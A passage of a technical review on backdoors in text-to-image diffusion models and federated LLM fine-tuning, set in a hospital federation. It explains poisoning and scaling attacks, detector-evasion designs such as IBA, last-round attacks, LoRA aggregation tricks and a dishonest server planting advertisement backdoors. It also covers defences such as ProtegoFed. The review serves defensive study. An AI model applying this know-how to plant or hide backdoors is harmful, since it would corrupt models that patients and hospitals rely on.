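A backdoor in the denoising network can make the model generate images it could not generate before, because the attacker trains the part that produces the picture. The earliest attacks used noise as the trigger. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two of them, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. Both train the network to produce one fixed image, such as an orange cat, when a chosen pattern is mixed into the starting noise, and to produce normal pictures when the pattern is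 absent.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues that backdoors triggered by the starting noise have little practical value, because an attacker can't choose that noise on somebody else's computer. It proposes a backdoor that needs no action from the attacker after the model is released. The model produces subtly harmful images of certain classes at a rate set by the attacker, and these images corrupt any software trained on them. That would be a serious problem for the hospitals, whose synthetic photographs are meant for training software. The objection to noise triggers is weaker in a federation, because every member has a copy of the model and can choose its starting noise. This doesn't help a member deceive others, but it could help them extract hidden information from the model.

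Later attacks on the denoising network put the trigger in the prompt. BadT2I fine-tunes the network on mismatched pictures and captions. EvilEdit needs no training data and directly rewrites the cross-attention weights that carry a word's meaning into the picture. Villan Diffusion trains a LoRA adapter. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) confirms that an adapter is enough. Its adapter reaches success rates of up to 99.8% and otherwise behaves like a harmless add-on. *BadBlocks* (2025) found that some blocks are much more vulnerable than others, and planted backdoors by training only the weakest.

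### Survival under clean fine-tuning

How well an image backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data depends heavily on the method used to plant it. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by five methods, including their own Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA), and then fine-tuned the text encoder on clean captioned photographs. The table gives the attack success rate in percent after different numbers of fine-tuning steps.

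| Method | Where the backdoor sits | 0 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 97.25 | 96.25 | 94.50 | 93.75 |
| IBA | Text encoder | 97.50 | 96.25 | 89.50 | 85.50 |
| Villan Diffusion | Adapter in the denoising network | 99.50 | 98.50 | 96.00 | 71.25 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | 75.75 | 65.75 | 34.75 | 12.25 |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | 65.50 | 64.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |

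The backdoors in the text encoder survived best, even though the researchers retrained that part. This is consistent with language models, where clean training has little direct effect on a backdoor if the clean data lacks the trigger. The backdoors in the denoising network probably faded because they had learned to respond to particular embeddings, and the retrained encoder produced slightly different ones.

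This makes the ranking a poor guide for a federation that freezes the text encoder and trains the denoising network. Freezing the encoder keeps the embeddings the same, so a backdoor in the encoder would remain intact, while one in the denoising network would have to survive that network's training. The test was also short, with 500 steps of 16 images each, or 8,000 images in total.

Experiments that fine-tuned more of the model had mixed results. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the trigger is a meaning instead of a particular word. The attack's success rate stayed above 90% after both full and LoRA fine-tuning on clean data, and above 97% after the researchers pruned up to 30% of the model by removing weights that seemed unimportant. The clinic advertisement of Zhu and colleagues also had a meaning as its trigger, but it faded, so triggers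 of this kind are not equally durable in every model.

In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on clean data gradually weakened their backdoors, and that LoRA weakened them less than full fine-tuning did. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* reported the same difference for text classifiers.

### Detecting a triggered prompt

Searching a diffusion model for an unknown backdoor is hard. A classifier has a limited number of labels, so a defender can test each one as the attacker's possible target. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an image generator has no fixed set of labels to test, and that it is difficult to trace gradients back through the denoising steps, which can number in the thousands. Many defences therefore look for suspicious prompts while the model is running.

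T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which show where in the picture each word has its effect. A trigger often takes over the whole picture, so the maps of all the words start to look alike. One version of T2IShield measures the average distance of the maps from their mean:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^i - \bar{M} \rVert$$

Here $M^i$ is the map of word *i*, $\bar{M}$ is the mean map and *L* is the number of words. If a prompt has two words and each map has only two pixels, normal maps might be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives *F* = 0.71. With a trigger they might be (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which gives *F* = 0.14, and the detector would flag the prompt. A second version compares the maps in more detail. Another defence, UFID, makes small changes to the prompt and checks whether the pictures stay unusually similar.

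Zhang and colleagues tested UFID and both versions of T2IShield on 400 triggered prompts per backdoor method. The detectors caught 86% to 97% of the Villan Diffusion prompts and 64% to 89% of the Rickrolling prompts. They caught at most 4% of the EvilEdit prompts, which is no better than chance, since they also flagged 6% to 15% of prompts given to an unmodified model. T2IShield missed the BadT2I prompts, but UFID caught 40.5% of them.

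IBA, which the researchers designed to evade these checks, had detection rates of 3% or less. Its trigger is a sentence structure, as in "His dog in the yard barked at the man", so a small change of wording breaks it and the picture returns to normal. The attacker also trains the model to produce ordinary-looking attention maps for triggered prompts. Randomly altering characters and words in every prompt is a strong defence against the older methods, but it makes normal pictures much worse.

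The most persistent methods in the table are therefore not always the hardest to detect. Rickrolling hardly faded, but the detectors flagged most of its prompts. EvilEdit evaded the detectors, but a short run of fine-tuning removed most of it. IBA was both persistent and hard to detect.

### When several attackers use one model

People often download an image model, modify it and publish the result for others to modify again, so one model can accumulate backdoors from several strangers. Wang and colleagues studied whether these backdoors interfere with each other. In their main experiment, eight attackers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another. Each attacker linked triggers to its own set of substitutions, such as drawing a sandwich in place of sunglasses.

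Depending on the method, the attacks interfered with one another or with the model's response to ordinary prompts. Rickrolling's average success rate fell from 74.2% with 50 planted substitutions in total to 62.7% with 500. With Nightshade, which poisons training images, the success rate rose slightly, from 81.8% to 86.7%, but the share of ordinary prompts that the model drew correctly fell from 83.2% to 59.1%. Villan Diffusion never worked in this setting, although a single such backdoor reached 99.5% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. One person judged each picture, with 100 pictures per model, so small differences are unreliable.

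Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Two attackers may link the same concept to different targets, so that training pulls the weights in incompatible directions, much as clean training can work against a backdoor when their gradients conflict. Attention maps for different substitutions may also overlap, so that one substitution disturbs another's region of the image. The main experiment varied the number of substitutions but kept the number of attackers at eight, so it can't separate the damage caused by conflict between attackers from the damage caused by the model having to learn so many associations.

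The same researchers designed an attack, Hydra, that avoids most of this interference. It selects rare words that disturb other concepts as little as possible and trains the model to ignore those words in unrelated prompts. With eight attackers and 500 substitutions, Hydra's success rate was 97.5%, and the model still drew 96.6% of ordinary prompts correctly. In a separate test, five attackers using other methods modified the model after Hydra. Hydra's success rate was 89.2%, compared with 98.8% when it was the only attack, so a model's owner can't count on a later attacker to destroy an earlier backdoor. Detectors also did poorly, with F1 scores from 8% to 66%. A perfect detector scores 100%, and both missed triggers and false alarms lower the score.

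The attackers in the chain had only one turn each. In a federation, they would train in parallel and could renew their backdoors in every round. The experiments show that backdoors can conflict, but not how strongly they would conflict when model updates are averaged.

### Evidence from federated training

Few experiments have planted backdoors in image generators during federated training. One line of work on federated diffusion models uses triggers to steal data. The attacker gets a client to train the shared model to reproduce private images in response to hidden triggers, and can then use a copy of the model to retrieve the images. The attack worked with plain averaging of client updates. Defences that compare the distances between updates could filter out the malicious update at first. The attacker then got past them by concentrating on the most important weights and adjusting the size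 of the update.

Older experiments used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2022) had malicious clients add a pattern covering less than 0.5% of the picture to their training images. The shared generator stopped producing usable medical images. The follow-up, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), states that the attacker's aim is to make training fail. The hospitals would notice this sabotage, so it is not a hidden backdoor. Jin and Li restored robust training by combining a server-side check for malicious clients with a constraint on each client's local training.

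All the success, persistence and detection rates given above for text-to-image models come from central training. A backdoor in a frozen text encoder should survive federated training, like any other backdoor in frozen base weights. It is much less certain that a single client could plant a lasting text-triggered backdoor through adapters in the denoising network, because its adapter would be averaged with nine honest ones.

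Huang, Hong and colleagues reconstructed training images from the gradients that clients share when they train a diffusion model together. The hospitals would therefore have good reason to protect patients' photographs with secure aggregation, although this would make a malicious client harder to detect.

The hospitals have a simpler option for the text encoder if the denoising network was originally trained with a published encoder that stayed frozen. They can download that encoder from its original developer and use it in place of the supplier's copy. This should remove a backdoor that the supplier added to the encoder, without reducing image quality, but it would not remove a backdoor in the denoising network.

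## Backdoors planted through clients' updates

Even if the base model is clean, any hospital could plant a backdoor by training its copy on questions that contain a trigger, paired with the answers it wants, and uploading the result as an ordinary update. Averaging shrinks the malicious change, and the other hospitals' training gradually erases it once the attacker stops. Attackers have found ways around both problems.

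### Dilution and scaling

Suppose 100 equally weighted clients take part in a round, so each client's change is divided by 100 before it is added to the shared model. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to raise one weight from 0.20 to 0.25. Reporting a change of 0.05 would move the shared weight by only 0.0005, so the attacker reports a change of 5 instead. This brings the weight to 0.25 if the other 99 changes roughly cancel out. They cancel out most fully late in training, when the model has nearly stopped improving and the clients' remaining changes point in different directions.

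*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as model replacement, because the attacker in effect substitutes its own model for the average. An attacker with a share *p* of the average has to multiply its change by 1/*p*, so one of ten equal hospitals needs a factor of 10. If that hospital has 4,000 of the federation's 40,000 records, it could reduce the factor to 2 by claiming to have 36,000, which would raise its share from 0.1 to 0.5. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight to rule this out.

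Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated an image classifier with 100 clients and a next-word predictor with 83,293, one per Reddit user. Under the servers' settings, the scaling factor for a malicious update was about 100 in both cases. After a single such update, the backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on normal inputs did not suffer. Poisoning the training data without scaling the update failed to plant a backdoor in one round. In the word predictor, an attacker with about eight clients averaged a 50% success rate over 100 rounds. Only 100 clients took part in each round, so the server would be expected to select one of the eight about once in those 100 rounds.

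The server can detect a scaled update by its size, unless secure aggregation hides individual updates. In BackFed, a scaled one-round attack on an image classifier had a success rate of 99.4% under plain averaging and 0% when the server capped the size of each update.

An attacker can also send normal-sized updates over many rounds, but whether this works depends on the number of clients. As a rough model, suppose the attacker's update would complete the backdoor if nobody else took part, and honest training removes 5% of the backdoor each round. One attacker among 100 clients then adds 1% of whatever is missing each round, and the backdoor levels off at about 17% of full strength, where gains and losses balance. With one attacker among ten clients, the attacker adds 10% of what is missing, and the backdoor levels off at about 67%. Backdoor strength is not the same as ASR, but the model fits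 the news-classification results of Li, Wang and colleagues. In their tests, a lone malicious client did far better among ten clients than among 100 devices, where it also missed most rounds.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, measure persistence as a lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves for which ASR stays above a threshold, usually 50%. If round 1 is the first round without the attacker and $\kappa$ is the threshold, the lifespan is

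$$l = \max\{t : \text{ASR}_t > \kappa\}$$

This formula gives the last round above the threshold, although the paper's wording refers to the first round below it. If ASR in successive rounds is 90%, 60%, 45%, 55% and 40%, the formula gives 4, but ASR first drops below 50% in round 3. Such recoveries occurred in experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where image backdoors weakened soon after the attack and then grew stronger again.

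Backdoors tend to fade faster when the trigger resembles honest data. In the word predictor, backdoors triggered by a common phrase such as "like driving" faded sooner than those triggered by unusual phrases, although even a weak backdoor with a common trigger worked for more than 20 rounds. The clinic advertisement of Zhu and colleagues probably faded for the same reason. Rare triggers lasted longer in the word predictor partly because embeddings made up 94% of its weights, and each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own text.

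Neurotoxin extends this idea to all of a model's weights. In a typical round, a small share of the weights receives most of the change. The attacker can estimate which weights these are from the previous round's shared update and trains the backdoor only in the others. For example, honest training might undo 20% of the attacker's change to a heavily updated weight in each round, but only 1% of its change to a lightly updated one. More than half of the attacker's change would then survive for 3 rounds in the first weight and 68 rounds in the second.

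Restricting the backdoor in this way also makes it harder to learn. In one test, avoiding the most heavily updated few percent of the weights raised the backdoor's lifespan from 44 rounds to 197, but avoiding nearly half of all weights cut it to 6.

### Lifespans in language models

Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin mainly on an LSTM, an older kind of language model that processes text one word at a time. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares Neurotoxin with the attack it proposes, using both an LSTM and GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights. In both studies, the models predicted the next word of Reddit posts, and the attacker tried to make them complete certain phrases with insults. Ten of 8,000 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was malicious during the attack. The table gives each backdoor's lifespan in rounds. In the "ordinary attack", the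 malicious client trains on poisoned data without avoiding any weights.

| Model and study | Rounds of attack | ASR threshold | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 50% | 11 | 67 | – |
| LSTM, Zhang and colleagues | 80 | 50% | 44 | 197 | – |
| LSTM, Choe and colleagues | 100 | 3% | 36 | 118 | 166 |
| GPT-2, Choe and colleagues | 30 | 50% | 355 | 391 | 565 |
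| GPT-2 with capped updates, Choe and colleagues | 30 | 80% | – | 257 | 317 |
| GPT-2 with capped updates, Choe and colleagues | 30 | 50% | – | 423 | 561 |
| GPT-2 with capped updates, Choe and colleagues | 30 | 20% | – | 485 | 561 |

Backdoors lasted much longer in GPT-2 than in the LSTM, even with the ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues had already seen this difference in their own tests and suggested that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the attack on GPT-2 began in round 0 and the attack on the LSTM began in round 2,000.

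Neurotoxin's advantage almost disappears in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues report this too, and explain that GPT-2 is so easy to backdoor that the ordinary attack leaves little room for improvement. The 36-round difference in the table is too small to mean much. Capping updates should hinder the attack, but Neurotoxin lasted 32 rounds longer with a cap than without one, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

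SDBA chooses which layers to put the backdoor in, instead of avoiding individual weights throughout the model. Choe and colleagues tested the backdoor in one part of the model at a time. In GPT-2, it lasted longest in the first half of the feed-forward layers, which respond to patterns in the text. Avoiding busy weights within those layers did not help, although it did in one layer of the LSTM. So in GPT-2, the choice of layer seems to matter more than the choice of weights within it. SDBA also outlasted Neurotoxin in T5, a question-answering model with 220 million weights.

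The GPT-2 lifespans may be slightly too long by Zhang and colleagues' definition. The formula in *SDBA* counts from the first malicious round, which would add the 30 rounds of the attack. The LSTM figures can't have been calculated with that formula, because the ordinary attack's lifespan of 36 rounds is shorter than the attack itself. The order of the three methods is the same either way.

### Why lifespans vary so much

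BackFed tests many attacks under common conditions, on models with fewer than 20 million weights. With plain averaging, backdoor lifespans in its image classifiers ranged from 0 to 299 rounds. Training continued for only 300 rounds after the attack, so 299 means that the backdoor survived to the end. Some of the zeros don't show that a backdoor faded. For example, an attack with rare pictures as triggers had a lifespan of 0 in one classifier because its ASR peaked at 50.5%, barely reaching the threshold.

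In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) show how much the threshold matters. They trained a small classifier across four clients, one of them malicious, to find crimes and accidents in surveillance video. The trigger was low light, which made the classifier label incidents as normal. When the attacker poisoned only some rounds, ASR peaked at 56.7% on average, so the backdoor would barely pass a 50% threshold. But ASR then stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds. Some of this ASR may not be due to the backdoor, since even a clean classifier would probably miss some incidents in low light.

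Attacking in every round produced a stronger backdoor than attacking occasionally, but it faded faster, so peak attack success rate (ASR) is a poor guide to how long a backdoor lasts. In one setting, ASR fell below 25% and stayed there after 53 rounds, compared with 250 rounds for the occasional attack.

BackFed also found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share the same training data. If their data differs, they avoid different weights, so their combined changes spread into weights that honest clients use. A single dishonest hospital wouldn't have this problem. Dao and colleagues also point out that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing, which may make the backdoors look more reliable than they would be on new text.

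The server's settings also affect how long a backdoor lasts. The less the server moves the shared model towards the clients' average in each round, the longer a backdoor takes both to plant and to fade.

The language models in BackFed kept their backdoors much longer than Zhang and colleagues' LSTM did under the ordinary attack. In both an LSTM and ALBERT, a small transformer that classified the sentiment of tweets, ASR stayed above 95% for all 200 rounds after the attack. But the attack was much stronger. The attacker controlled 10% of all clients and scaled their updates for 200 rounds, and the server didn't cap them. Zhang and colleagues capped updates and allowed one malicious client per round, in as few as 40 rounds. A backdoor's lifespan therefore depends on the whole experimental set-up, not only on the type of attack.

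The longest-lasting backdoors are in image classifiers. *SPA* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) reports one that still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, whereas conventional backdoors typically decayed within 100 to 200. The method adjusts the trigger until the model's internal representation of a triggered picture resembles that of the target class. Honest training keeps reinforcing the features of that class, so it may also preserve the backdoor. In BackFed, a related kind of optimised trigger fooled an image classifier up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned it. That part of the attack exploits an existing weakness of the classifier, so honest training has no planted change to overwrite. It is unclear how well these methods would work on a model that writes free text, which has no fixed classes for a trigger to imitate.

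### Attacks in the last rounds

A backdoor doesn't need to last long if the attacker can plant it just before training ends. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) consider a system in which participants train one after another. They distinguish the number of malicious steps needed to plant a backdoor from the number of honest steps it then survives. Their defence relies partly on honest training to wear backdoors away, and it assumes that attackers don't know when training will stop, because otherwise they could poison only the final steps.

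The ten hospitals would normally know when training ends, because they would have agreed on the date. In a federation that averages updates, model replacement works best in the final rounds, when the honest changes nearly cancel out. A dishonest hospital could therefore send normal updates until the last round and then send one scaled update, if the server doesn't check its size. The hospitals could respond by keeping the number of rounds secret, or by adding rounds without announcing in advance which will be the last. The backdoor's lifespan would then matter again, but the GPT-2 results suggest that even a few hundred extra rounds might not remove it.

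### What LoRA changes

The server usually averages the hospitals' *B* and *A* matrices separately. The product of these averages can differ from the average of the hospitals' products, and this difference can hide an attack. Suppose the matrices are 1×1, and one hospital sends *B* = 4 and *A* = 0 while another sends *B* = 0 and *A* = 4. Both products are 0, so neither adapter would change the model by itself. But both averages are 2, and their product is 4, so the combination does change the model. A server that checked each hospital's product would not detect this.

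More generally, let a share $\alpha$ of equally weighted clients be malicious, with average matrices $B_m$ and $A_m$, and let $B_h$ and $A_h$ be the averages of the honest clients. The server's combined adapter is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2 B_hA_h + \alpha(1-\alpha)(B_hA_m + B_mA_h) + \alpha^2 B_mA_m$$

If two of ten clients are malicious, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The purely malicious product gets a weight of 0.04, compared with 0.2 if the malicious clients sent identical adapters and the server averaged whole products. Separate averaging therefore dilutes the attackers' adapter more, but it also creates two mixed products, each weighted 0.16, that combine one malicious matrix with one honest matrix. The attackers can estimate the honest matrices from the averages that the server sends back each round, and choose their malicious matrices accordingly.

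*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on servers that check the matrices *A* and *B* separately. The malicious clients keep each matrix within the normal range, so the server detects nothing unusual, while the product of the two gradually shifts the model over many rounds. The researchers tested the attack on GPT-2, ChatGLM-6B and LLaMA models with up to 33 billion weights, usually with two malicious clients out of ten.

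The attack made several models' output worse. ChatGLM-6B's grammar errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3, and its perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose from 21 to 70. The share of openly malicious answers rose from 1.43% to 6.55% in LLaMA-7B and from 3.13% to 5.13% in LLaMA-33B. LLaMA-13B's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference answers, are unreliable because they fall from 0.83 to 0.71 in the paper's text but rise from 0.77 to 0.83 in its results table.

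These results show general damage and bias but don't establish a triggered backdoor. Dong and colleagues prepare the malicious adapter with a set of trigger inputs but don't compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger. They also argue that the damage would persist under later honest updates, but they don't test what happens when the attackers leave.

The mismatch disappears if all clients use the same frozen *A* and train only *B*, because the average of the products then equals the average *B* times *A*. FLoRA also removes the mismatch, by stacking the adapters. Neither method prevents an ordinary backdoor, since the malicious product still enters the average. Chen and colleagues showed that malicious clients can plant a working negative-statement backdoor through LoRA, at least when up to four of ten clients are malicious.

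There is little evidence on how long such a backdoor lasts. None of the lifespan experiments above used LoRA, and Chen and colleagues describe the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning of large language models as underexplored. LoRA could shorten lifespans, because each value in an adapter affects a whole row or column of the weight update, which may leave an attack like Neurotoxin fewer weights that other clients' updates barely change. Adapting only the attention layers would also keep attackers out of the feed-forward layers that SDBA uses in GPT-2. On the other hand, backdoors lasted far longer in GPT-2 than in the LSTM, and federations now often fine-tune models more than 50 times larger than GPT-2 small.

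## Backdoors planted by poisoned data or by the server

A federated model can contain a backdoor even if every hospital trains honestly. The hospitals may unknowingly train on poisoned examples, or the server may alter the model after combining their updates.

### Poison spread over honest clients

Few hospitals have enough well-written answers to patients' questions, so they might add material from public websites or from logs of chatbot conversations. Anyone who contributes to such a source can slip in examples that contain a trigger. If several hospitals use the source, they all receive the same poisoned examples.

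*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked ChatGPT to add an invitation to click a malicious link whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly", and it did. A company that later trained a model on logs of such conversations would be training on poisoned examples.

Averaging dilutes a change that only one hospital makes, but not one that they all make. If all ten push a weight by 0.01 towards the backdoor, the shared weight also moves by 0.01. The result is roughly what the hospitals would get by training one model on all their data, including the poisoned data.

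The researchers had ten simulated clients fine-tune Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on general-knowledge questions for 100 rounds, using rank-4 LoRA adapters. The trigger was either the word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf". With 10% of the training examples poisoned, ASR was between 93% and 99.5%, and the ordinary word worked about as well as the meaningless strings. With 2% poisoned, ASR was still above 70%. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed.

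The number of affected clients also matters. When one client in ten had poison in 10% of its data, ASR stayed below 1%. With four such clients, it rose above 60%. Those four held twice as much poison in total as all the clients in the test where each had 2%, but the attack was apparently no more effective. An attacker therefore seems to gain by spreading poison thinly over many hospitals, as would happen if many of them used the same poisoned public source.

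These experiments varied the percentage of poisoned data but not the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. If that also holds in federated training, a large federation could be vulnerable when well below 2% of its data is poisoned.

### The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio

Zhao, Hu and Liu treat the backdoor as a weak signal that many updates have in common. To find its direction in weight space, they subtract the clean clients' average update from the affected clients' average update and scale the result to length 1:

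$$\hat{v} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{\text{aff}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar{\Delta}_{\text{aff}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) compares the part of the shared update $\Delta$ that points in this direction with the rest of the update:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{proj}_{\hat{v}}\, \Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \text{proj}_{\hat{v}}\, \Delta \rVert^2}$$

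Suppose a model has two weights, and clean clients send an average update of (4, 0) while affected clients send (4, 2). The backdoor direction is (0, 1). If two of ten clients are affected, the shared update is (4, 0.4) and the BSNR is 0.16/16, or 0.01. If five are affected, the shared update is (4, 1) and the BSNR is 1/16, or about 0.06.

In this example, the ratio grows with the square of the number of affected clients. The researchers predicted and measured growth that was closer to linear, so real updates don't combine as neatly as they do in the example.

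During training, the BSNR rises quickly, peaks and then slowly decays. At first the model almost never gives the attacker's output, so the poisoned examples produce large gradients. The ratio peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest. Once the model has learned it, the poisoned examples produce almost no gradient, and the affected clients' updates look much like those of other clients. The ratio can therefore be low late in training while the backdoor still works, and a server that only starts inspecting updates then may find nothing unusual.

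The ratio peaks earlier when more clients are affected. The peak rises until about half of the clients are affected, then falls because few clean clients remain for comparison, even though the backdoor itself keeps getting stronger. If every client is affected, the ratio cannot be calculated. It also cannot serve as an alarm, because calculating it requires knowing which clients have poisoned data.

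### Whether existing defences fail

Zhao, Hu and Liu found that two existing defences worked against this threat as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Krum, which favours updates close to the others, and FreqFed, which groups updates by their frequency patterns and keeps the largest group, both held ASR close to 0, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 2 points. A third defence, FoundationFL, let ASR rise gradually. All three failed when clients with poisoned data became the majority. Krum and FreqFed treat the majority's updates as normal, and by then those updates contained the backdoor. The paper calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, which is a broader claim than these results support.

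*ProtegoFed*, a later paper from the same group, tests the worst case, in which 10% of every client's data is poisoned, across 25 clients. In 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, ASR stayed at 74% or more with Krum and at 93% or more with FreqFed. In two of the three exceptions, the attack was weak even without a defence. In the third, where the trigger was a biblical writing style, both defences cut ASR from 99% to about 20%.

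The hospitals' protection would therefore depend on where the poisoned data came from. If three of the ten had bought data from the same careless supplier, Krum or FreqFed would probably keep the backdoor out, but only by rejecting useful updates from honest hospitals. If all ten had used the same public website, neither defense would be likely to help.

### Filtering the examples instead of the updates

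ProtegoFed looks for poisoned training examples before the hospitals turn them into updates. A backdoor sends many different inputs to one output. ProtegoFed relies on earlier research that found this simple mapping shows up mainly in the low frequencies of a network's gradients.

ProtegoFed separates the frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. For two numbers *a* and *b*, the slow part is (*a* + *b*)/√2 and the fast part is (*a* − *b*)/√2. A gradient of (3, 3) becomes (4.24, 0), which is all slow, and (3, −3) becomes (0, 4.24), which is all fast.

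The procedure runs once, before training:

1. Each hospital calculates a separate gradient for every training example, using only the adapter matrix *B* in the model's last layer, and transforms it into frequencies.
2. It sorts its examples into clusters, assumes that the largest cluster is clean, and sends the centre of that cluster to the server.
3. The server clusters the hospitals' centres, averages those in the largest group and sends the result back as a global centre.
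4. Each hospital adds the global centre to its own examples and clusters them again. It keeps the examples that fall in the same cluster as the global centre and discards the rest.

The exchange with the server helps hospitals with few examples or many poisoned ones. If 70% of one hospital's public data were poisoned, its largest cluster would be the poisoned one, but the global centre, which comes mostly from the other hospitals, would correct the mistake. GraCeFul, an older filter designed for centralized training, has no such exchange. When ten clients each ran it on their own data, it found only 47% to 79% of the poison.

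The choice of matrix *B* also matters. When ProtegoFed used *A* from the same layer instead, it found only 37% of the poison in one test. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to *A*'s random starting values. A simpler explanation may be that *B* starts at zero. While *B* is zero, changing *A* doesn't affect the model's output, so the gradient for *A* contains no information about the example.

In the main tests, with 25 clients, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0 in all 16 combinations. It also reduced ASR to 0 in nine models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. When no examples were poisoned, wrongly discarding clean ones lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. The procedure took about 13 seconds, or 1% of the training time.

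ProtegoFed fails when poison outnumbers clean data on every client. It worked in one test where poison outnumbered clean data on 60% of the clients, but half of those clients had one backdoor and half had another, so neither group of poisoned centres was as large as the clean group. If all the poisoned clients had held the same poison, the server would presumably have classified it as clean.

ProtegoFed also assumes honest participants. Filtering on the honest clients hardly changed when up to 40% of all clients deliberately sent poisoned centres. But the malicious clients also trained on their own poisoned data, and when they made up 40% of the total, ASR was still 40%. Adding FreqFed reduced it to 0. A dishonest server would be a more basic problem, because it could send a false global centre and make the hospitals discard their clean examples.

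The filter may also miss backdoors with varied outputs. Every attack in the main tests added the same sentence to the answer. When the researchers linked one trigger to four different outputs, ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples. The backdoor barely worked in that test, with an ASR of 0.75% even without a defence, so the missed examples did little harm. But Zhu and colleagues showed that a backdoor with another kind of varied output, an advertisement that the model adapts to each question, can work very well. Nobody has yet tested ProtegoFed against this kind of backdoor.

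### Recovering text from updates

Unlike a supplier of poisoned data, a dishonest server controls the model but has none of the hospitals' records. It can recover some of the records' text from the hospitals' updates, which contain traces of it.

The traces come from the way a network learns. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, or vector. When a layer of weights processes tokens with vectors $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the gradient for those weights is

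$$G = \sum_i x_i e_i^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ is the error signal that training sends back for token *i*. Every column of *G* is a mixture of the token vectors in the training text. An observer can therefore take each word in the vocabulary and measure how far its vector lies from anything that these columns can produce by mixing.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and the text consists of the single word "fever", at (2, 1). Every column of the gradient is then a multiple of (2, 1). "Fever" lies on the line formed by these multiples, while "rash", at (1, −2), is at distance 2.24 from it. The observer concludes that the text contained "fever" and not "rash". The test gets harder as the text gets longer, because the vectors of enough different words can be combined to produce any vector, so every word in the vocabulary seems to fit.

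This test recovers a set of words without their order, but other methods recover more. *SOMP* (2026) reports that an earlier method, DAGER, can reconstruct entire batches of text exactly, but that text-recovery methods have generally scaled poorly to large amounts of text. *TIGER* (2026) warns that such failures may lead people to underestimate the privacy risk, because the attacks may be weak rather than the updates safe.

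### A server that adds an advertisement

Zhu and colleagues show that recovering a set of words is enough to help a dishonest server. Their server recovers likely words from some of the updates and gives them to another language model, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, which uses them to write new medical questions and answers. Some of these examples contain the request for a clinic and the advertisement. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the model on all the examples and releases it.

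The researchers tested whether the server needs the hospitals' data to poison the model. After four clients had trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on medical questions, the researchers poisoned it with examples from different sources. DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers out of 10.

| Source of the poisoned examples | ASR | Score on ordinary questions | Score on triggered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 7.69 | – |
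| Synthetic, from GPT-4.1 | 93% | 4.67 | 4.24 |
| Public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 | 5.35 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 | 6.13 |
| Words recovered from updates, expanded by GPT-4.1 | 95% | 7.41 | 6.02 |

The synthetic examples planted the backdoor but badly damaged the model's ordinary answers, which the hospitals would notice. The public dataset also damaged ordinary answers, and its backdoor seldom worked. The clients' data gave a reliable backdoor in a model that otherwise seemed normal, and the recovered words did almost as well. GPT-4.1 wrote the examples in both the second row and the last, so the recovered words seem to account for most of the difference between them. The lower scores on triggered questions are partly due to the scoring rules, which count any promotion as bias. The comparison used only one public dataset and one set of synthetic examples, so a better substitute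 for the clients' data might exist.

The attack requires few resources. Recovering text from 5% of the updates was enough for an ASR of 90% or more in the tests that varied this share. With 20% of the updates, recovery, writing and the final fine-tuning added about an hour and a half to a training run.

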